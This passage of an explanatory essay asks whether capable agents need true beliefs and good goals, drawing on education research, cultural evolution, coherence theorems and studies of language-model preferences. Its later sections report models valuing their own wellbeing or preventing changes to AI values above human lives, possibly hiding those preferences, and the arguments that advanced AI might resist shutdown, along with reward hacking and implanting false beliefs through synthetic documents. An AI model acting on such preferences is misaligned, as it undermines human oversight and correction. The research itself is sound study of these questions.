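| School-entry dates | Children born just before and just after the cut-off for starting school | 5.2 points |
| Changes in the law | People who reached leaving age before and after the government raised it | 2.1 points |
| Earlier test scores | People with the same earlier score but different amounts of later education | 1.2 points |

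The estimates based on birth dates and schooling laws are more trustworthy because children don't choose their birthdays or the school-leaving age. In one of the best natural experiments, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with districts making the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that among more than 100,000 men, each additional year of schooling raised scores at about age 19 by an average of 3.7 points.

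Comparing people with the same earlier score is less reliable. Suppose two children get the same mark at ten, and only one goes on to university. A single test measures ability imperfectly, and the one who went was probably somewhat more able by 18 than the mark suggested. The comparison would then mistake a difference that existed before university for an effect of university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in a large British data set. They also corrected for an adult numeracy test that was too easy to separate the best performers. The estimated gain for each year of higher education fell from around one point to 0.4.

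Schooling may also improve particular skills more than general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten more tests at about 70. Those with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the advantage was in specific skills rather than in the general ability common to all the tests.

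### Why heritability does not settle the matter

Differences in test scores are substantially heritable, but it doesn't follow that differences between cultures are largely genetic. Heritability is the share of the differences within a group that is associated with genetic differences among its members. As Pinker told Deutsch in their conversation, it is always relative to the people in the sample.

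A gardener mixes a packet of bean seeds and sows half in a tray of rich soil and half in a tray of poor soil. Soil, light and water are uniform within each tray, so any differences in height between plants in the same tray must be genetic, and heritability within the tray is 100%. Yet the plants in the rich soil are taller on average, and this difference is entirely due to the soil.

The Flynn effect is a real example of this. IQ was highly heritable within each generation, but the gap in scores between generations was environmental. Heritability within two groups therefore doesn't show what causes a gap between them.

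### Luria's interviews, and what a test measures

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to Central Asia, mainly Uzbekistan. The government was opening schools there and forcing peasants onto collective farms. Luria wanted to know whether new ways of living and learning changed how people reasoned, so he compared illiterate villagers with neighbours who had some schooling or had helped run a farm.

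In one task he showed people pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which did not belong. Many villagers said that all four belonged together, because the tools are useless without wood. About four in five of the 26 illiterate peasants grouped objects in this practical way, while all 12 of the young people with a year or two of school put the tools together. In another task he told people that all bears in the far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Some villagers replied that they had never been there and that he should ask somebody who had.

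Luria thought schooling and collective work had created new forms of abstract thought. But the people he compared also differed in age, occupation and how much contact they had with officials. Villagers may also have had good reason to be guarded with educated strangers while the state was seizing land and livestock.

Later researchers doubted that the villagers lacked the ability. A man who refuses to discuss bears he has never seen is reasoning well from a rule about when to make claims. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris gave similar puzzles to Brazilian adults who had not been to school. The adults solved them much more often when invited to imagine that the story took place on another planet. In Liberia, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied people who could read and write the local Vai script but had learnt it outside school. Literacy alone made little difference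 to how well people solved logical puzzles, but schooling made them better at solving the puzzles and explaining their answers.

Even the same task can measure different things in different places. The psychologist Joseph Glick described Kpelle farmers in Liberia who sorted objects by use, placing a knife with the food it would cut. They said a wise man would do it this way. When the researchers asked how a fool would do it, the farmers put the tools in one pile and the foods in another. They had been able to sort by type, the supposedly advanced answer, all along, but considered it stupid.

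In 1979, Robert Serpell asked children in Zambia and England to copy patterns. The English children did better with pencil and paper, and the Zambian children did better with wire, which many of them used to make toys. The two groups did equally well with clay. A researcher who had used only pencils would have reported that the groups differed in their ability to perceive patterns. To compare average scores fairly, psychologists have to show that people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each question right, whichever group they belong to. Tests used across cultures often fail this condition.

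Luria's work is therefore better evidence that culture changes which ways of thinking people use, and when, than that it gives them new reasoning abilities. This still matters for effectiveness, because someone who won't reason about imaginary bears may also not reason about bridges that haven't been built, as an engineer must.

### Techniques that nobody fully understands

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that human ability depends mainly on techniques accumulated over generations, much less on how well individuals reason. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, made flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers copied them but apparently left out steps that make nardoo safe, and it probably destroyed the vitamin B1 in their bodies. Both men died,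 although they were eating plenty of nardoo. A companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Manioc, a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people, presents a harder problem. Bitter varieties release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so most of the other steps seem pointless. A clever cook who tested them by leaving them out would save time and see no immediate harm. But the remaining cyanide can damage the thyroid gland over years and sometimes paralyse the legs.

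After Portuguese traders brought manioc to Africa, it spread faster than the methods for detoxifying it, and outbreaks of paralysis still occur there when people are short of time, water or other food.

People can even follow a useful practice for a false reason. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, women avoid certain large sea fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. Joseph and Natalie Henrich estimated in 2010 that this cuts the risk of fish poisoning by about 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. Some women correctly believed that they should avoid shark, but gave the false explanation that eating it would give the baby rough skin.

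Such cases challenge Deutsch's view that nobody can copy a complex new skill without understanding what each part is for. He can reply that the Tukanoan cook understands a good deal, such as that grating prepares the root for washing. But she need not understand what makes the process valuable, and she might well make it worse if she criticised it freely. Where food can poison people slowly, respecting tradition can be more rational than criticising it. However, the recipe only solves problems that earlier generations have met, so people who rely on it can be helpless with a new plant.

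Henrich argued in 2004 that the number of people sharing a technique determines whether it improves or decays. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Learners typically fall short of that person by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. They also vary by an amount β, so that a few do better than their teacher through luck or insight. The average skill then changes in each generation by

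−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners. More learners mean a better chance that somebody excels and becomes the next teacher. If α is seven times β, the skill improves in any population above about 620. If α is nine times β, it takes about 4,550.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older layers of Tasmanian sites but hardly any in newer ones. Henrich argued that the island's population, roughly 4,000 when Europeans arrived, was too small to maintain the hardest skills.

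One critic, Dwight Read, argued that foragers' tools depend mainly on local conditions, such as how risky it is to rely on a few sources of food. Krist Vaesen and colleagues added in 2016 that bone points may have been useful for making warm clothes, which mattered less as the climate improved, and that giving up fish could have been sensible where seals and shellfish were plentiful. Much of what historians know about Tasmanian tools also comes from colonists who were destroying the society they described. The model's population estimate is uncertain too, because a modest change in the ratio of α to β multiplied the necessary population by seven, and nobody has measured this ratio for a real craft.

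In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect across the Pacific by counting the kinds of fishing tools that early observers had recorded in ten island societies. The smallest population, about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and the largest, about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations also tended to have more complicated tools. But the relation was loose. One society of fewer than 5,000 people had 43 kinds, and another of about 8,000 had 19. Ten societies is also a very small sample, and studies of foragers elsewhere have often found no clear relation. Experiments give some further support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review, reports that cumulative improvement is more likely in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly connected.

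### The wheel experiments

Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested in 2019 whether a technology can improve without anybody understanding it better. They gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where its centre of mass lies when it starts. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five.

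Over the 14 chains, the average speed of the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, when the maximum was about 154. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score was 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, only a little better than guessing.

In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory. Wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited a theory about one factor learnt more about it and less about the other. They mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory, so they never saw what else mattered, which is a small, harmless example of what Deutsch fears from tradition.

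Researchers in Lyon repeated the experiment with changes and reached the opposite conclusion. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, reports that understanding increased along with performance. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran it a third time, with 90 participants in Gothenburg. People who built faster wheels wrote better theories, but scores on the quiz about pairs of wheels were unrelated to wheel speed or the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the quiz was flawed, because it tested participants on comparing wheels when they had practised building them. If so, the French students may have understood more than their scores showed.

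In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied how much participants could understand about the task, instead of quizzing them. They ran two experiments with 900 people in total. Some participants moved the weights on a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four unlabelled sliders that followed the same rules as the wheel, and received a payment for each setting. For a third group, a computer had shuffled the payments among the settings, so there was no pattern to work out by reasoning.

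Earnings rose over the generations in all three groups, so keeping whatever works can produce improvement without any understanding. But people earned more when there was a pattern to find, and in the second experiment most of this advantage came in the first three generations. People did not earn measurably more when they knew the task involved a wheel and watched it roll.

In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin made a similar point about the original study. He said that imperfect understanding is still understanding and that learners do not tinker at random. Boyd still thought that the evidence on balance favoured accumulated culture.

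These experiments also made it easy to learn without understanding, because participants saw an accurate score after every attempt and so always had true beliefs about which arrangements had worked. If the score had been wrong, or had arrived ten years later, as the effects of cyanide do, participants would have had little basis for selecting better arrangements. So accumulated technique can replace a correct explanation, but the actual results still have to influence what people do.

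### Societies that punished criticism

If effectiveness depends on openness to criticism, societies that suppress criticism should be less effective. Soviet biology is the classic example. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on characteristics acquired from their surroundings. With Stalin's support, he had genetics teaching and research banned in 1948. Geneticists lost their jobs. Some were already dead, including Nikolai Vavilov, who had built one of the world's largest seed collections and died in prison in 1943. Lysenko also taught that plants of the same species do not compete, so foresters sowed acorns in tight clusters, and most of the trees died. He kept much of his influence until 1964.

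It is hard to say how much this reduced food production, because Soviet farming also suffered from forced collectivisation, which caused the famine of the early 1930s before Lysenko had much power. The damage to biology is clearer, since a generation of students learnt no genetics while researchers elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA.

Lysenko's declared goal of larger harvests was worthwhile, but his methods did not work and nobody could safely tell him so. His case supports the claim that goals and beliefs must be open to criticism, but not the claim that effective agents need worthwhile goals.

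Better numbers exist for Nazi Germany, where the new government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome professors in April 1933. Mathematics lost about 18% of its professors. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare them. He estimated that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the effect lasted for decades. Allied bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last.

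Waldinger also found that when the quality of a mathematics department's professors fell by one standard deviation, its doctoral students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a leading journal. Meanwhile, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that patenting by American inventors rose by about 31% in the fields of chemistry where German Jewish émigrés worked.

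These figures mainly measure the loss of able people rather than the loss of criticism. Waldinger also found that losing good colleagues in their own department did not measurably reduce the published output of scientists who stayed in Germany. If daily criticism from those colleagues were essential, we would expect some effect, although scientists can also argue through letters and journals.

The V-2 rocket is a reason to be cautious about Aaronson's view that Germany's defeat was a sign that good morals attract ability. Wernher von Braun's team built the rocket, the first object to reach space, as a weapon for a murderous state, and prisoners assembled it in conditions that probably killed more people than the rocket did. The engineers did not need a worthwhile purpose to test their engines, see them explode and argue about why.

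The Soviet Union is an even stronger counterexample to any simple link between freedom and achievement. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961. Its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, had spent years as a prisoner. Soviet mathematicians such as Andrei Kolmogorov and Israel Gelfand were among the best in the world.

One explanation is that researchers in these fields could still criticize each other's work. A mathematician could point out a gap in a colleague's proof without seeming to attack the Party, and it was hard to deny that a rocket had exploded. The state also protected work it needed. In 1949 officials planned a conference to denounce "idealist" physics, including interpretations of relativity and quantum theory, but cancelled it, reportedly because physicists warned that the atomic bomb depended on both theories. Like the chemist Mullis,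 the country could excel in one field while being credulous in another.

Dogma in one field did sometimes hold back work in another. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich devised a mathematical method for making the best use of a factory's machines and materials. The method suited a planned economy, but it assigned values to scarce resources that resembled prices, and Marxist doctrine held that value came from labour. His main book on the subject did not appear until 1959, by which time Americans had developed similar methods independently. The ban on certain economic ideas had blocked useful mathematics, much as Deutsch would expect, but this happened over decades in which the Soviet Union also built hydrogen bombs and spacecraft.

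### From societies to single minds

The historical cases support the value of knowledge and open criticism more than the value of good final goals. They also concern societies, and a society can be open to criticism when its members are not. A professor may defend a mistaken theory until he dies, but the society can still abandon it if younger colleagues are free to attack it and students can choose whom to believe. The society revises its beliefs partly by replacing people, which a single mind with the same stubbornness cannot do.

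Suppression also works differently in a society than in a single mind. Soviet geneticists often knew that Lysenko was wrong but kept quiet out of fear. A mind that cannot question one of its beliefs may have no part that knows the belief is false, so we can't infer from Lysenko's effect on biology how much ability such a mind would lose.

A closed society can also borrow from open ones. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union, which had fallen behind in computing, decided to copy an IBM design, and its engineers then built thousands of the machines. A mind that could not question some of its own ideas might benefit in the same way from other people's criticism, provided it could recognise a result worth copying.

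## Whether capable agents have consistent preferences

A group can have inconsistent preferences even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three sisters vote on a holiday. Anna ranks the Alps first, Brighton second and Crete third. Beth ranks Brighton first, Crete second and the Alps third. Clare ranks Crete first, the Alps second and Brighton third. By two votes to one, the sisters prefer the Alps to Brighton, Brighton to Crete, and Crete to the Alps, so whichever place they pick, a majority would rather go somewhere else.

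A single person with these preferences could keep losing money, in what philosophers call a money pump. Say he holds a ticket to the Alps and will pay 1 dollar for any swap he prefers. A travel agent can charge him a dollar to swap the Alps for Crete, another to swap Crete for Brighton, and a third to swap Brighton for the Alps. He then has the ticket he started with and is 3 dollars poorer, and the agent can begin again.

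In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses cases like this to argue that certain preferences are irrational. An otherwise rational agent with such preferences would in some situation pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew beforehand what choices it would face. Some AI researchers also conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will not have such preferences. If they are right, a highly effective mind needs consistent goals, which is one version of the dependence claim.

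### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what consistency requires when outcomes are uncertain. Their theorem has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, Anna prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes the Alps at least as much as Brighton, and Brighton at least as much as Crete, she likes the Alps at least as much as Crete.
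- **Independence.** If she prefers the Alps to Brighton, she also prefers a coin toss between the Alps and staying at home to a coin toss between Brighton and staying at home.
- **Continuity.** If Brighton is her second choice, some gamble between the Alps and Crete is better than Brighton, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem states that Anna meets all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

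To find Anna's utilities, we can set the Alps at 1 and Crete at 0, then ask which gamble between them she likes exactly as much as Brighton. If it is a 40% chance of the Alps and a 60% chance of Crete, the utility of Brighton is 0.4. We can predict that she would give up Brighton for an even chance of the Alps or Crete, since that gamble has a utility of 0.5.

The theorem allows any outcome to get a high number. An agent that only wants to make paperclips can meet all four conditions. A kind doctor fails the first if she can't rank saving one patient's sight against saving another's hearing. A proof that capable machines will have consistent preferences would therefore not be a reason to expect those preferences to be good.

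### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the usual argument for expecting consistency:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards than others it could have chosen, unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not choose such strategies.
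3. So they will be representable as maximising expected utility.

People who accept this often add that these AIs would probably seek power and resist being switched off.

Thornley denies that any theorem supports the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losing money. Some of the other theorems people cite are about beliefs and don't constrain preferences. Another assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they depend on further assumptions that may be false.

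Thornley concentrates on completeness. A woman might be offered either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album and prefer neither. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer the egg with a dollar added to it. But she may well still have no preference, because the two things are so different. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

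The gap seems to expose her to a loss. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, which is reasonable because she doesn't prefer what she had. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone, which also seems reasonable, but leaves her a dollar poorer than when she started. Thornley answers that she can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Since she turned down the egg with the dollar, she would keep the album rather than take the egg alone. The rule doesn't make her act against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

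Thornley proves that the rule always works this way if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. The man with the holiday tickets doesn't meet the first condition. The rule would save his money, but only by making him turn down Brighton when he prefers it to Crete.

One critic combined a money pump for completeness with an existing theorem and claimed that the result was a coherence theorem after all. Thornley answered that the pump rules out only cycles, which is less than transitivity requires. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, their preferences contain no cycle but are not transitive. Another critic thought completeness quite reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. People are an obvious candidate, though the critic could answer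 that we would be more effective with fewer gaps in our preferences.

The rule also makes an agent look more consistent over time. After the woman has given up the egg and the dollar, she treats the album as better than the egg alone, as she would if she had always preferred it. As she keeps trading, her past choices will fill more of the gaps in her preferences. But another woman with the same preferences could start with different offers and fill the gaps differently, so we couldn't have predicted their choices from a single list of utilities.

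Thornley's objection succeeds against the claim that capable agents must maximise expected utility. We can still expect such agents to avoid inconsistencies that often lose them something they want. As with false beliefs, the loss depends on which choices an agent faces, and few people meet a trader who knows their preferences well enough to exploit the inconsistencies.

### How language models rank outcomes

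In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told each model to answer only "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. They asked each question repeatedly in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

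They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their method, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and checked whether they predicted the others.

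The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles like the holiday-maker's also became rarer, occurring in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, whereas random choices would produce them in a quarter of triples. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

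Averaging over the two orders in which a pair of options can be presented makes models look more consistent in one respect. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it chooses each outcome half the time, and the method counts this as indifference even though the choice depends only on the order.

The results also illustrate that consistent preferences can be bad. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate how much of one thing a model would exchange for another. OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

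Newer models give similar results under the same procedure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven of them and correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But it also found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a ranking from a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what a model will work for.

### Changing the question

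Mazeika and colleagues checked whether how they asked the question mattered. They translated it into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased it, relabelled the options, and placed it after long passages about software. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed.

Several studies in 2026 made more demanding changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same kind of choice as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video diary script. The broad order of 50 outcomes barely changed between tasks (the average correlation was 0.96), but about 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one task was about two and a half times the rate in another.

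Some of the changes affected important choices. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings. It was also the most sensitive of the five models to the task, while the smallest model was the least sensitive, so greater capability did not bring greater stability here. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether a model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user wanted to read. A speechwriter, for example, may praise low taxes one day and public spending the next without changing their opinion.

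A model's preferences can also become inconsistent when the options change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote six variations of each, three less desirable and three more. One series might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. If a model prefers the weak drug to a new library, it should also prefer the cure to the library. They had models compare all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A series passed against an unrelated outcome only if the model never chose a better version over that outcome less often than a worse one.

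On average, models passed 59.5% of the time, even though they picked the better of two versions from the same series about 97% of the time. So they might prefer the cure to the weak drug, the weak drug to the library, and the library to the cure, a cycle like the one that ruined the holiday-maker.

The test is strict because a single small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, even though most of the curves rose overall. It is also lenient in one way, because a model that makes the same choice in every version passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80%, but its choices changed unusually little from version to version, which may have inflated its score.

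Ajayi and colleagues found no clear rise in consistency with size. They did find that reasoning before answering helped every model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

With reasoning, however, the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5, fell from about 80% to 71%. Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, perhaps because the people who wrote their training text disagree most about these subjects.

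That suggests a model may be more like the three sisters than like Anna alone. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports this, reporting that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than one does. Each ranking could be consistent even if the model's choices, taken together, were not.

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how much wording affects models' preferences. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) tried 50 ways of asking for a choice between names, cities or numbers, and found that the phrasing could make a preference appear or disappear. When the prompt was phrased as a command, for example, models seemed to favour whichever option came first. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models about flights,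 restaurants and products, and found that changes in wording and order made little difference. The results may differ because of the topics. A traveller has reasons to prefer a cheap direct flight, but almost nobody has a reason to prefer one number to another, so small features of the question can decide the answer.

Huang and Diggans also found that preferences varied considerably between models, though each model's own preferences were consistent. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that more capable models had more similar utilities. If both results hold, models may agree that saving a life is better than receiving a kayak but still disagree about restaurants.

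### The hot mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then at Google, proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argued that pursuing a single well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on behaviour, and that this constraint should become harder to meet as a system becomes more complex.

Sohl-Dickstein used a survey to test whether more intelligent agents are less coherent. One group of people ranked animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. In every category, those that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. According to Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends. It measured their impressions, and people may notice contradictions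 more easily in a famous person whose life they have read about than in a beetle.

Jakub also argued that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence. A company with ten employees may be better organised than the same company with 100,000, as one commenter said of Google, but the large company can do far more.

Sohl-Dickstein and others later replaced the survey with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

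error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the separate answers differ from their average. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high has bias and no variance. A scale that is right on average but gives a different reading each time has variance and no bias. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

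incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A system can become better and less coherent at the same time by this measure, as three invented systems show:

| System | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |
| Third | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 90% |

The second system has less than half the error of the first, but its incoherence is 75% instead of 10%. The third has less bias and less variance than the first but is the least coherent of the three, because its bias has shrunk more than its variance.

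Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but variance made up more of their error. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

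The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means that their grasp of the goal improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

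Developers can reduce incoherence by averaging several answers, which divides the variance by the number of answers but doesn't change the bias. With three answers, the second system in the table would have a variance of 0.01 and an incoherence of 50%. Averaging works for exam questions but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email. Letting models reason more also reduced incoherence slightly in most cases, which fits the improvement that Ajayi and colleagues found in the GPT-5.4 family.

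Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that their measure of incoherence can't support this. A superintelligence with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as extremely incoherent but could still overpower everyone. The measure would also count a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question. The critic added that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

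The critic was right that the word "incoherence" misled readers. One of the researchers agreed in a reply and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" in the revised paper, and their revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. They call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding.

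An agent can also fail in inconsistent ways while pursuing a consistent goal. A burglar who wants the same jewels every night may try the back door on Monday, fall off a drainpipe on Tuesday and set off the alarm on Wednesday. To learn whether an AI has a stable goal, we would have to look at what it is trying to achieve as well as how it fails.

The study also left out the kind of error that would most resemble a stable bad goal. A model trained on a faulty score can learn to miss the real target in the same way every time, as in reward hacking, but Hägele and colleagues chose tasks in which they believed the score measured what people wanted. They expect this kind of bias to make up most of the remaining error as models become more capable, because greater skill removes the other errors but makes a model better at pursuing the faulty score.

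## Whether an AI can be trained to be capable with false beliefs or bad goals

In a few days, researchers can test how a false belief or a bad goal affects a language model's abilities, which would be unethical to do with a child. They take a finished model, fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of new texts), and compare its abilities before and after. If effectiveness depends heavily on true beliefs and good goals, a model that acquires a false belief or a bad goal this way should get worse at other things too.

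### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, trained models to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Most recipes call for about 350°F. The researchers began with a description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then listed the kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, wrote documents of those kinds, and revised each one to remove contradictions. The researchers trained the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary text from the internet. They counted a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaved as though the claim were true.

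Two of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, did about as well as before training on tests that included general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics. GPT-4o-mini got much worse, which the researchers attribute to the cruder kind of training that OpenAI's service allowed. They also taught Haiku false instructions for making an illegal drug and a poison, and its score on college chemistry questions did not fall.

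This is weaker evidence against the dependence claim than it seems, because an error about ovens gives a model no reason to get its algebra wrong. How far the error spreads to the model's other beliefs matters more. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model that thinks astronomers found a new planet in 2025 should also expect publishers to revise their astronomy textbooks. If the new belief doesn't affect the model's other beliefs, the model has learnt to do little more than repeat a sentence.

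In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and found that the model often used them in distantly related tasks. The model with the false belief about cakes used it when writing software for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A model with a false belief about gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

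How firmly a model held a falsehood depended on how plausible it was to begin with:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Survived challenges, and looked like genuine knowledge inside the model |
| A recent event within the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Survived challenges, and sometimes looked like genuine knowledge |
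| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but looked different inside the model |
| A gross error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Affected the model's answers, but often gave way when challenged |

Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple programs that predict whether a statement is true from a model's internal numbers as it processes the statement. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained the probes to separate truth from falsehood. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about recent events. But detecting a false claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the invented documents also had quirks of style that a probe could pick up.

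The challenges were quite severe. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They had another model argue against the falsehood for four rounds. They let a model designed for long reasoning think for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one variation, they labelled every training document as a fake written to make models believe something false. This weakened only the models' belief in blatant falsehoods.

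Deutsch calls a mind irrational if it has lost the means of finding some of its errors. These models come close to that on one subject, and they still seem generally capable. But they may be able to question the belief and just not be in the habit of doing so. Slocum and colleagues suspect that developers don't currently reward models for criticising what they deeply believe, and that future training might.

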